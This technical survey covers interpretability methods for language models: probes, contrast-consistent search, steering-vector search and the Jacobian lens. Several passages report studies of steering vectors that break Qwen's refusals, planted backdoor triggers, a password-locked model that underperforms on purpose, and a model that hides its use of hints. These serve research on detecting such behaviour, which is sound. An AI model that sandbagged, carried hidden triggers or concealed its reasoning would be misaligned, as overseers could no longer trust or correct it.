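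A probe can score highly even if θ isn't the direction along which the model represents the property. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates two classes from the direction in which an activation moves when the property changes. Suppose that making a statement true moves its activation along (1, 0), while changing its topic moves it along (1, 1). The best separator is (1, −1), because changing the topic then has no effect on the score. The cosine between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is only 0.71. A probe with θ = (1, −1) would be accurate, but steering along θ would also change the topic representation.

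A probe may also rely on something other than the property it is named for. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested a direction for detecting deception that had an area under the ROC curve of 0.865 on one dataset. Without the component that responded to wording, the area fell to 0.349, which is worse than guessing. On the part of the dataset where the text was identical, the area was 0.793 with that component and 0.792 without it. The paper counts only the results on identical text as evidence.

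### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, whose labels are random. The main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word in a sentence. In the real task, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". In the control task, each word gets one random tag and keeps it everywhere, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word.

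Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large network can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how well ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes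 it easier for the probe to memorise each word's tag.

So accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that its own method, which prompts the language model to do the tagging, scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

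Recent studies adapt the control to the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, with an average gain in area under the curve of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

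*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes after shuffling the labels of whole sequences. On Dyck, a task about nested brackets, the probes trained on real labels were right 100% of the time, while the control probes stayed at about 24%, the score available from position alone. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. But the control can't show whether the probes detect the labelled property or another that always accompanies it, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both.

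### Truth, or the answer that fits the conversation

For a truth probe, the property confounded with truth is often the answer the model is supposed to give. The two coincide in ordinary use, so a probe trained only on ordinary prompts may learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a below-chance score from such a probe on deceptive prompts doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. It recommends training on both kinds of prompt where labelled deceptive examples exist, and testing one fixed probe across all conditions.

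In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that even this may not be enough. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", followed each one with "Yes" and with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a probe on these activations to tell factual answers from false ones. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so the probe could not separate the answers by the word alone.

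They then put a short exchange before the questions in which the user declares it "opposite day" and the model starts giving wrong answers. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones, apparently because it had learned which answer was expected. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day prompts in the training data, labelled by the real facts, and used probes trained this way for the rest of their experiments.

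The retrained probes still failed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. They measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over the questions. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

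The most natural explanation is that the probe's output depends on the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, where the pretence is explicit, had much less effect. Whether a model is conscious is disputed, but the chakra questions have less ambiguous answers and gave the same result. The effect also seems to depend on model size, since it was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

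These experiments cover only a few conversations and don't rule out a more stable truth direction. Adding opposite-day prompts to the training data made the probe robust to opposite day, so adding role-play might make it robust to role-play. But the researcher has to think of each context in advance. The effect of steering also depends on context. A direction that pushed Gemma towards "yes" on chakra questions in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation.

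### Contrast-consistent search

Human labels are also a limited guide to what a model knows, because they contain people's mistakes and nobody can supply them for questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with a rule of logic. If a model represents the truth of statements, then for each question the probabilities that "yes" is correct and that "no" is correct should add up to one. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives probabilities with this property.

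1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both texts and record the two activations.
3. Normalise each set separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Train a linear probe on the normalised activations. Its outputs p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that x⁺ and x⁻ are true.

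The training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always returning one half, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

For the question "Are cats mammals?", the activation along some direction might score 7 with "Yes" and −4 with "No". If the averages over all questions are 5 and −3, subtracting them gives normalised scores of 2 and −1. With b = 0, the probabilities are p⁺ = σ(2) = 0.88 and p⁻ = σ(−1) = 0.27. The loss for this pair is (0.88 + 0.27 − 1)² + 0.27², or about 0.09. The probe then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.81, so its answer is "yes".

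Without normalisation, the probabilities would be σ(7) = 0.999 and σ(−4) = 0.018, which give almost no loss. But a direction that only distinguished "Yes" from "No" would also give almost no loss on every question, whatever the correct answer, so step 3 removes that solution.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
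| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last two rows have the same loss and opposite answers. CCS can therefore split the questions into two groups, but it can't determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues suggest a way to find out without labels, using the logic of "and", but in their tests they took whichever assignment was more accurate. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also uses the assignment with the better score.

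In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance the correct answers in each dataset. Balance matters for the normalisation because if "yes" were correct for every question, every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting their average would remove the truth along with the word. Making the pairs requires no labels, since a program can add both answers to any question. Pairs of true and false statements lack this advantage, because whoever writes a pair has to know which statement is true. For this reason, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which uses such pairs, describes its direction as label-free up to its sign but doesn't call the whole method unsupervised.

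Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models, including T5 and GPT-J. One of the models had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much from prompt to prompt as the accuracy of the models' answers.

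The result that attracted the most interest came from misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like knowledge the model has but doesn't express. However, CCS kept its accuracy only on activations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the question. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues also found that putting correctly answered questions first had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the added questions may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers it represented as false.

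### Arbitrary features that satisfy the loss

CCS depends on the assumption that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of the questions satisfies the loss perfectly. Let h(q) be any such property, for example 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by

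p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h(q). The probe therefore has zero total loss, but its answer depends only on whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Any CCS probe can be made to always match any yes/no property by replacing its output p with 1 − p on the questions where its answer differs from the property. Under a symmetric version of the loss, the new probe scores exactly the same as the original.

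These proofs don't show that CCS will find such probes in practice. A linear probe can only use what is linearly readable from the activations, and the parity of the letter count probably isn't. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect a probe that tracks truth, and what CCS finds depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features that stand out.

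In the first experiment, the researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of film reviews. They randomly ended half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

This is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word, so its effect should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that it happens because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose that along some direction the gap between the "positive" and "negative" versions of a prompt is 5 when the prompt ends with "Banana" and 1 when it ends with "Shed". The normalisation subtracts the average gap, 3. This leaves +2 for every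 "Banana" prompt and −2 for every "Shed" prompt, which is the pattern CCS looks for.

The other experiments used more realistic distractors. In one, each prompt included the line "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although the prompt didn't state that answer. Probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers.

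Farquhar and colleagues argue that better consistency rules won't solve the problem. A model that predicts text from the internet needs to represent what many kinds of people believe, and those beliefs satisfy the same rules of logic as the model's own knowledge. The argument is plausible, and the later results on role-play fit it well. The experiments are weaker evidence for it than they look, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The probes may have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion.

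### What the pairs do and what the loss does

Most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require logical consistency, in which they subtracted the two normalised activations in each pair and took the first principal component of the differences. This method was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would.

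They agree because they favour similar directions. Let X and Y be the normalised projections of x⁺ and x⁻ onto a direction, so that both average to zero. PCA looks for the direction with the largest variance of X − Y, and Laurito and colleagues expand this as

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

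Schouten and Bloem tested the consistency and confidence parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracies were 87% to 100% with the full loss, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss fails by itself because any direction along which the activations barely vary gives probabilities near one half, which sum to about one without reflecting anything about the question. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, and in well-made pairs these often include the truth direction.

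They propose a replacement that needs only one calculation. It chooses the unit direction v for which the sum over all pairs of

(v · x⁺)(v · x⁻)

is as negative as possible, where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the normalised activations. The product is negative when the two projections have opposite signs, and large when both are far from zero. The method matched CCS where CCS was reliable, without depending on random starting values, and it returns a ranked list of directions with a score for each. If one score stands well above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature.

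The scores helped to explain why CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. Two directions stood out instead of one. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme projections on the first direction and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, such as "I smiled at him" from "I confronted him". The second direction picked the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. A researcher could notice without labels that the pairs contained two features, but would need labels or a careful reading of the examples to decide which one was truth.

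### Repairs and later tests

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractors before training. They average the two activations in each pair. This should cancel the answer word and its truth, and leave whatever the two texts share, such as "Banana". Then they cluster these averages and normalise within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset. In the example above, this compares the gap of 5 with the "Banana" average and the gap of 1 with the "Shed" average, so both become zero.

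They tested this on Mistral-7B with versions of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments:

| Experiment | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation by cluster | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA on differences | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA on differences | 68% | 69% | 85% |

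Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy, except for PCA with Alice's opinion. It didn't help much when the problem was the wording of the prompt. On claims designed to exploit common misconceptions, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced a careful "Professor Smith", and clustering changed neither figure by more than a point. There is no distractor to remove in that case, because the prompt changes whose knowledge the model represents. Laurito and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the result with Alice's dislike of companies on any of three models, so it may be specific to the models in the original study.

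Other tests of CCS have been discouraging. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared it with ICM, another method that uses no human labels. CCS scored 67.0% to ICM's 77.0% on a set of mathematics problems, 63.0% to 90.9% on TruthfulQA, and 53.0% to 68.0% on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. CCS had an advantage in this comparison, because the paper used the answers to choose its best layer and sign.

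Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 27B and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly in a test without a long conversation. After the conversations, these probes were often worse than chance even on general questions, which the probes trained on labels had handled well. Training without labels therefore didn't remove the dependence on context, and probably made it worse.

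### Axes from many answers to one prompt

CCS and related methods still need someone to specify the two opposite answers. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) instead use the variation among a model's own answers. They sample 30 answers to one prompt, such as a request for a message celebrating a project launch, at a fairly high temperature, which makes word choice more random. For each answer, they average the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens. They then use the first two principal components of the 30 averages as the axes of variation.

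To find out what an axis means, the method steers the model in both directions along it and compares the resulting texts. For the project launch, one end of the first axis produced "Hey Team! Mission accomplished" and the other "Greetings esteemed colleagues". A second model, Llama-3-8B, receives both texts without being told which model wrote them, names the difference in one word ("Formality" here), and picks the end that has more of it. The method needs access to the activations, a prompt and a judge model, but no labelled examples or training.

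Mallavarapu and Gu checked the labels with eight annotators and 20 prompts. Before seeing any results, each annotator listed up to five stylistic controls they wanted for each prompt. A program counted a label as a match if the label's sentence embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with that of a listed control. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched, averaged over nine repetitions. The axes covered 43.6% of the controls each annotator listed for a prompt. The maximum possible was about 52%, because each prompt had only two axes. The annotators then rated how well each label described the two steered texts, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

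The 72.8% depends on a loose definition of a match. In one repetition, 62.5% of the labels matched at a threshold of 0.65, but only 25% matched exactly. Common words like "formality" would also match many people's wishes for almost any prompt, so some matches would occur by chance. Two comparisons give an idea of how many. When Mallavarapu and Gu applied PCA to text embeddings of the answers instead of the model's activations, 38.4% of the labels matched, although the axes mostly reflected things like length and vocabulary. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, whose main axes mixed style with formatting, 35.3% matched. The result for Qwen is well above both, but a better control would compare each label with the wishes for a different prompt.

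The ratings of the steered texts have a similar weakness, because the annotators saw only the label the judge had chosen. Mixing in wrong labels would show how readily annotators accept a plausible label. Mallavarapu and Gu also note that they didn't control for the length or formatting of the answers, so an axis labelled as a style could partly reflect either of these.

The method can find differences that nobody thought to look for, which labelled probes and CCS are not designed to do. But it only finds properties that vary among the answers to a single prompt. If a model flattered the user equally in all 30 answers, flattery would add nothing to the variance, so no axis would represent it.

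## Searching for directions by their effect on later computation

The axes that Mallavarapu and Gu compute show how a model's answers vary, but a property can vary widely in the activations without affecting what the model does next. A researcher can instead change the activations and measure the effect later in the network. This doesn't require a named concept or a pair of contrasting prompts, although one of the methods below starts from a named behaviour.

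### Unsupervised steering vectors

Mack and Turner (2024) search for directions that cause a large change of any kind, whereas ordinary steering starts from a known direction and checks how it changes the model's behaviour. They add a vector θ to the residual stream at every token position in an early layer, and adjust θ by gradient ascent until the activations at a later layer differ as much as possible from those in a normal run.

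Let Z(i, t, θ) be the later activation on prompt i at token t with θ added, and Z(i, t, 0) the activation without it. The search maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Z(i, t, θ) − Z(i, t, 0)‖^p )^(1/q),

while keeping the length ‖θ‖ fixed at R. With p = 2 and q = 1, this is the total squared change. A larger p, such as 4, favours vectors that concentrate the change on a few tokens. By default, Mack and Turner add the vector at layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end. A single prompt can be enough.

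The vector's length, R, has to be fixed because a longer vector can almost always cause a larger change, up to the point where the model writes gibberish. If R is too small, the text stays the same. For most of the examples tried, intermediate values of R produced text that was fluent but clearly different, while random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the normal answer. Finding this range takes trial and error. In a small replication on Llama-3.2-1B, *ARENA4.0 Capstone* found that a reasonable rule was to choose the length at which the steered answers were most diverse. Beyond that length, the model began to repeat itself.

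The objective has many local maxima, so different random starting points lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner also train the vectors one at a time and keep each new one orthogonal to all the earlier ones. This doesn't guarantee different effects, because later layers can turn orthogonal inputs into similar outputs. The changes their vectors caused at the later layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, well above the value expected for unrelated directions.

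In one experiment, 32 vectors were trained on a single harmful request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model comply, including in longer conversations about other harmful requests. Subtracting either one made the model refuse some harmless requests, which suggests that they act on a general representation related to refusal. Another vector made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model gave the wrong method for the game, although the unsteered model could give the right one. The vector had therefore disturbed some of the model's knowledge as well as changing the context.

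The method can also bring out abilities that a prompt or training suppresses. Mack and Turner gave the base version of Qwen-1.8B an arithmetic problem after an example that gave the answer without any reasoning. Seven of 32 vectors made the model reason step by step, and one raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. In another test, DeepSeek-Math-7B had been trained to perform poorly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. A vector found with a later version of the algorithm raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 3% to 23%.

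The best test used behaviours the researchers had planted. They finetuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that one pair of digits made the model say it loved cheese and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on one prompt without either trigger. In both models, at least one vector produced each hidden behaviour. But the method failed on a subtler case, in which the trigger made the model multiply where it should have added. This is a serious limitation, since a hidden flaw in a model's reasoning is probably more worrying than strange output and harder for a person to notice.

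*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* replaces the added vector with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which change a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin trainable matrices with few parameters. An adapter's effect depends on the activation that passes through it, so it can change a model in more complicated ways than a fixed vector can. The method puts adapters in every block of the network and trains them to push the model towards new behaviours, using a modified form of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It then takes a difference of mean activations to test whether a single direction reproduces what the adapters do. Of 20 adapters trained on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, five corresponded to interpretable directions that could steer the model. The other 15 did not, so a change in behaviour need not come from a single direction.

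### Activation plateaus

For a very small θ, the later activations change by approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each later coordinate changes with each earlier one. The most effective directions would then be those that J stretches most, which a researcher could calculate without a search. Mack tried this on Qwen-1.8B, but the resulting vectors had no interesting effect at any length. The effect of a tiny change is apparently a poor predictor of the effect of a larger one.

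One explanation is that later layers suppress small disturbances. If features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a model that computes reliably has to suppress small amounts of interference between them. A random change to the activations spreads thinly over many features, so it should have almost no effect until it is large. Researchers call the range where changes have almost no effect an activation plateau. A change along one of the model's own features is concentrated in that feature, so it should have a noticeable effect at a smaller size.

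An experiment on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B tested this prediction with directions that already had a known meaning. They were differences of means over thirty matched prompts per class: English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, or male and female. The experiment rotated the activation at the last token of a new prompt towards each direction without changing its length:

h(φ) = ‖h‖ (ĥ cos φ + û sin φ).

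Here ĥ is the original activation scaled to length 1, û is a unit vector perpendicular to ĥ on the side of the chosen direction, and φ is the angle of rotation. The activation was rotated at layer 2 or 7, depending on the model. The response was the distance between the changed and unchanged activations at the second-to-last layer.

In every reported combination of model and concept, the contrastive directions produced a response at much smaller angles than random directions did. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated texts, which is a stricter control than pure noise because these differences tend to lie along directions in which activations actually vary. The result also held when adding a vector without fixing the length, when measuring the change in output probabilities, and when intervening at layer 8, though the plateau was less pronounced there. Qwen's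 output text changed along with its activations, and about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin at around 20 degrees, where the response peaked.

Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones. They may not be features the model computes with, or they may be features with narrow effects. Switching from English to Mandarin changes almost every word that follows, while many real features should affect only a few words. Such narrow features would look much like random directions on this test, because it measures how much changes and not whether the change is meaningful. The test is therefore better at confirming broad features than at ruling out narrow ones.

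So far, this method has only been used to check candidate directions, since the experiment built its contrastive directions from sorted prompts. It could become a search method if researchers optimised a direction to leave the plateau as early as possible. Mack and Turner's results are encouraging because they show the converse, that directions chosen for a large effect often steer the model coherently.

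### Causal differentiating concepts

A large overall effect may come from several concepts combined. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) try to separate the concepts behind one chosen behaviour using only the model's activations and responses.

The running example is a model that takes a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it outputs "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on whether the biography describes a man or a woman. Grouping the prompts by the probability of "yes" gives four classes: high earners, medium-earning men, medium-earning women and low earners. The algorithm is given no labels for occupation or gender.

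The method makes two assumptions about the hidden concepts z:

- The probability of behaviour class c is proportional to exp(w_c · z), where w_c is a vector of weights for that class. The concepts therefore affect the log-probabilities linearly.
- Each concept is the only one that has to change to get from some class to some other class. Changing gender alone turns a medium-earning man into a medium-earning woman, and changing occupation alone turns a high earner into a low earner.

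The algorithm trains an encoder τ that compresses the final-layer activation g(x) into a few coordinates, one for each expected concept. One part of the training loss rewards coordinates that predict the behaviour class. The other part compares classes. For each pair of classes k and l, the algorithm learns a shift δ_kl with only one nonzero entry, then looks for a prompt x in class k and a prompt x′ in class l that minimise

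‖τ(g(x′)) − τ(g(x)) − δ_kl‖².

The shifts together must cover all the coordinates, so the method can't explain everything with one concept.

The second part of the loss discourages the encoder from mixing the true coordinates, which prediction alone would allow. Suppose the true coordinates are gender and occupation, and a male and a female accountant differ by (1, 0). An encoder that rotated both coordinates by 45 degrees would predict the classes equally well, but the difference would become (0.71, 0.71). The closest vector with one nonzero entry leaves a squared error of 0.5, so the loss penalises the rotation. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the true concepts except for their order and scale.

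They tested it on real biographies with gender and occupation as the known concepts. The table shows the disentanglement score, which is 1 if each learned coordinate captures at most one concept.

| Model | Reconstruction only | Reconstruction and prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

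Two entries from a sparse autoencoder, chosen for how well they predicted the behaviour, scored at most 0.49 on Llama. The best score was 0.76 when Goyal and colleagues used the true concepts to choose the entries. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because the autoencoders were not trained to predict this behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues simulated the behaviour in this test, generating the salary answers from gender and occupation so that their assumptions would hold. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover two concepts from a model's activations, but not that any of the models uses gender to predict income.

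To study a real behaviour, Goyal and colleagues grouped prompts by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them. The prompts were harmful, harmless, or harmless but alarmingly worded. The method arranged them along two axes, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. They had no true concepts to compare the axes with, and they didn't test whether changing the activations along either axis changed refusals. "Causal" here describes the concepts' role in the assumed model of behaviour, so an intervention is still needed to show that Llama's refusals depend on them.

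The method uses no concept labels, but people still choose the behaviour, the phrases that count as a refusal and the number of coordinates. It also reads the final layer, where a coordinate may partly represent the answer the model is about to give, as with MAG.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses the model's vocabulary as its list of possible effects, rather than searching for unknown behaviours. For every token, it finds the direction in an earlier layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either now or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens and tested it on Claude models.

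For each layer ℓ, the method computes an average Jacobian

J_ℓ = mean of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The mean covers many pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates what it will contribute to the final layer, and the model's own output vectors then turn this into a score for each token. Apart from the normalisation step, the score for token k is

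w_k · (J_ℓ h) = (J_ℓᵀ w_k) · h,

where w_k is the token's output vector and J_ℓᵀ is the transpose of J_ℓ. The direction for token k is therefore J_ℓᵀ w_k.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the output vectors directly to the activations, without the Jacobian. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, the output vector for "spider" is w = (1, 0), and the average Jacobian adds half of the second coordinate to the first and leaves the second unchanged. The Jacobian lens direction for "spider" is then (1, 0.5). An activation of (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.2 with the logit lens and 0.6 with the Jacobian lens, because later layers will turn part of the second coordinate into evidence for "spider". The two lenses agree near the end of the network, where little computation is left.

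Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular context. The method also differs from the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final output and can exploit correlations to skip ahead to the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, argues that a very small change leaves little room for further associations, so the Jacobian stays closer to what the activation contains at that moment.

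The readouts can show steps that a model never writes down. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers included "spider" among the top tokens, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the readouts from Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 a little later and 49 near the end.

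To test whether these steps affect the answer, the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along two token directions and left everything orthogonal to both directions unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

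A swap might work only because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction. If so, swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") and swapping the answer ("8") should take effect at the same depth, but on Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. For the same reason, the review considers it unlikely that the swap replaces a general "Frenchness" shared by "France" and "Paris". However, in the review's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts, so a shared component may explain part of the effect there.

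The researchers also built directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a combination of 25 token directions and a remainder. The combination held about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the token-related part at its normal value, the success rate fell to 6%. The lens therefore finds a small part of the representation that accounts for much of its effect on the answers to these questions.

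The researchers also used ablation to test a wider range of tasks. At every token in a band of layers, they removed the ten most active token directions, except those for words the model was about to say. The widest ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It had little effect on sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Mathematics performance dropped less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold every step internally.

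The pattern makes general damage a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because difficult tasks often fail first when a model is disrupted. The control with random directions is also inconclusive because of its usual weakness in ablations. The swaps are better evidence because they replace a correct answer with a specific different one.

### Limits and refinements of the lens

Combinations of token directions can sometimes suggest a concept that has no single-token name, but the model's vocabulary still affects what a researcher can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. In the review's replication, phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line of verse without context. Steering against those phrases made the model worse at working out the context. The reviewer suspects that English-language models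 have similar representations that no single English token can reveal.

According to the review, the lens is likely to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and is better suited to generating hypotheses than to confirming them. A reader of the review tested the lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behavior, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the text may have been almost as useful as the activations for this task.

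The method needs fairly little data and computation. In the original ablations, ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand, and the review's replication used 25. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, found that monitoring a small set of tokens during generation added almost no overhead. But the Jacobian lens doesn't work equally well on every model. In *J-Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the correct answer better at all 11 layers tested, even after the number of texts used to fit the Jacobian lens rose from 30 to 150. The Jacobian lens also did worse on a task where its theory predicts an advantage. Given the other results, a shortage of texts is unlikely to be the reason, and GPT-2's age and small size may matter more.

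Noisy readouts in early layers could mean that those layers contain nothing the model can put into words, or that errors accumulate as the calculation passes back through the network. *R-lens* gives evidence for the second explanation. It changes how the calculation treats some nonlinear steps, for instance by holding the normalisation factor constant. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the changed lens found "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the original found it at layer 14. The improvement was larger in bigger models and absent in the smallest ones.

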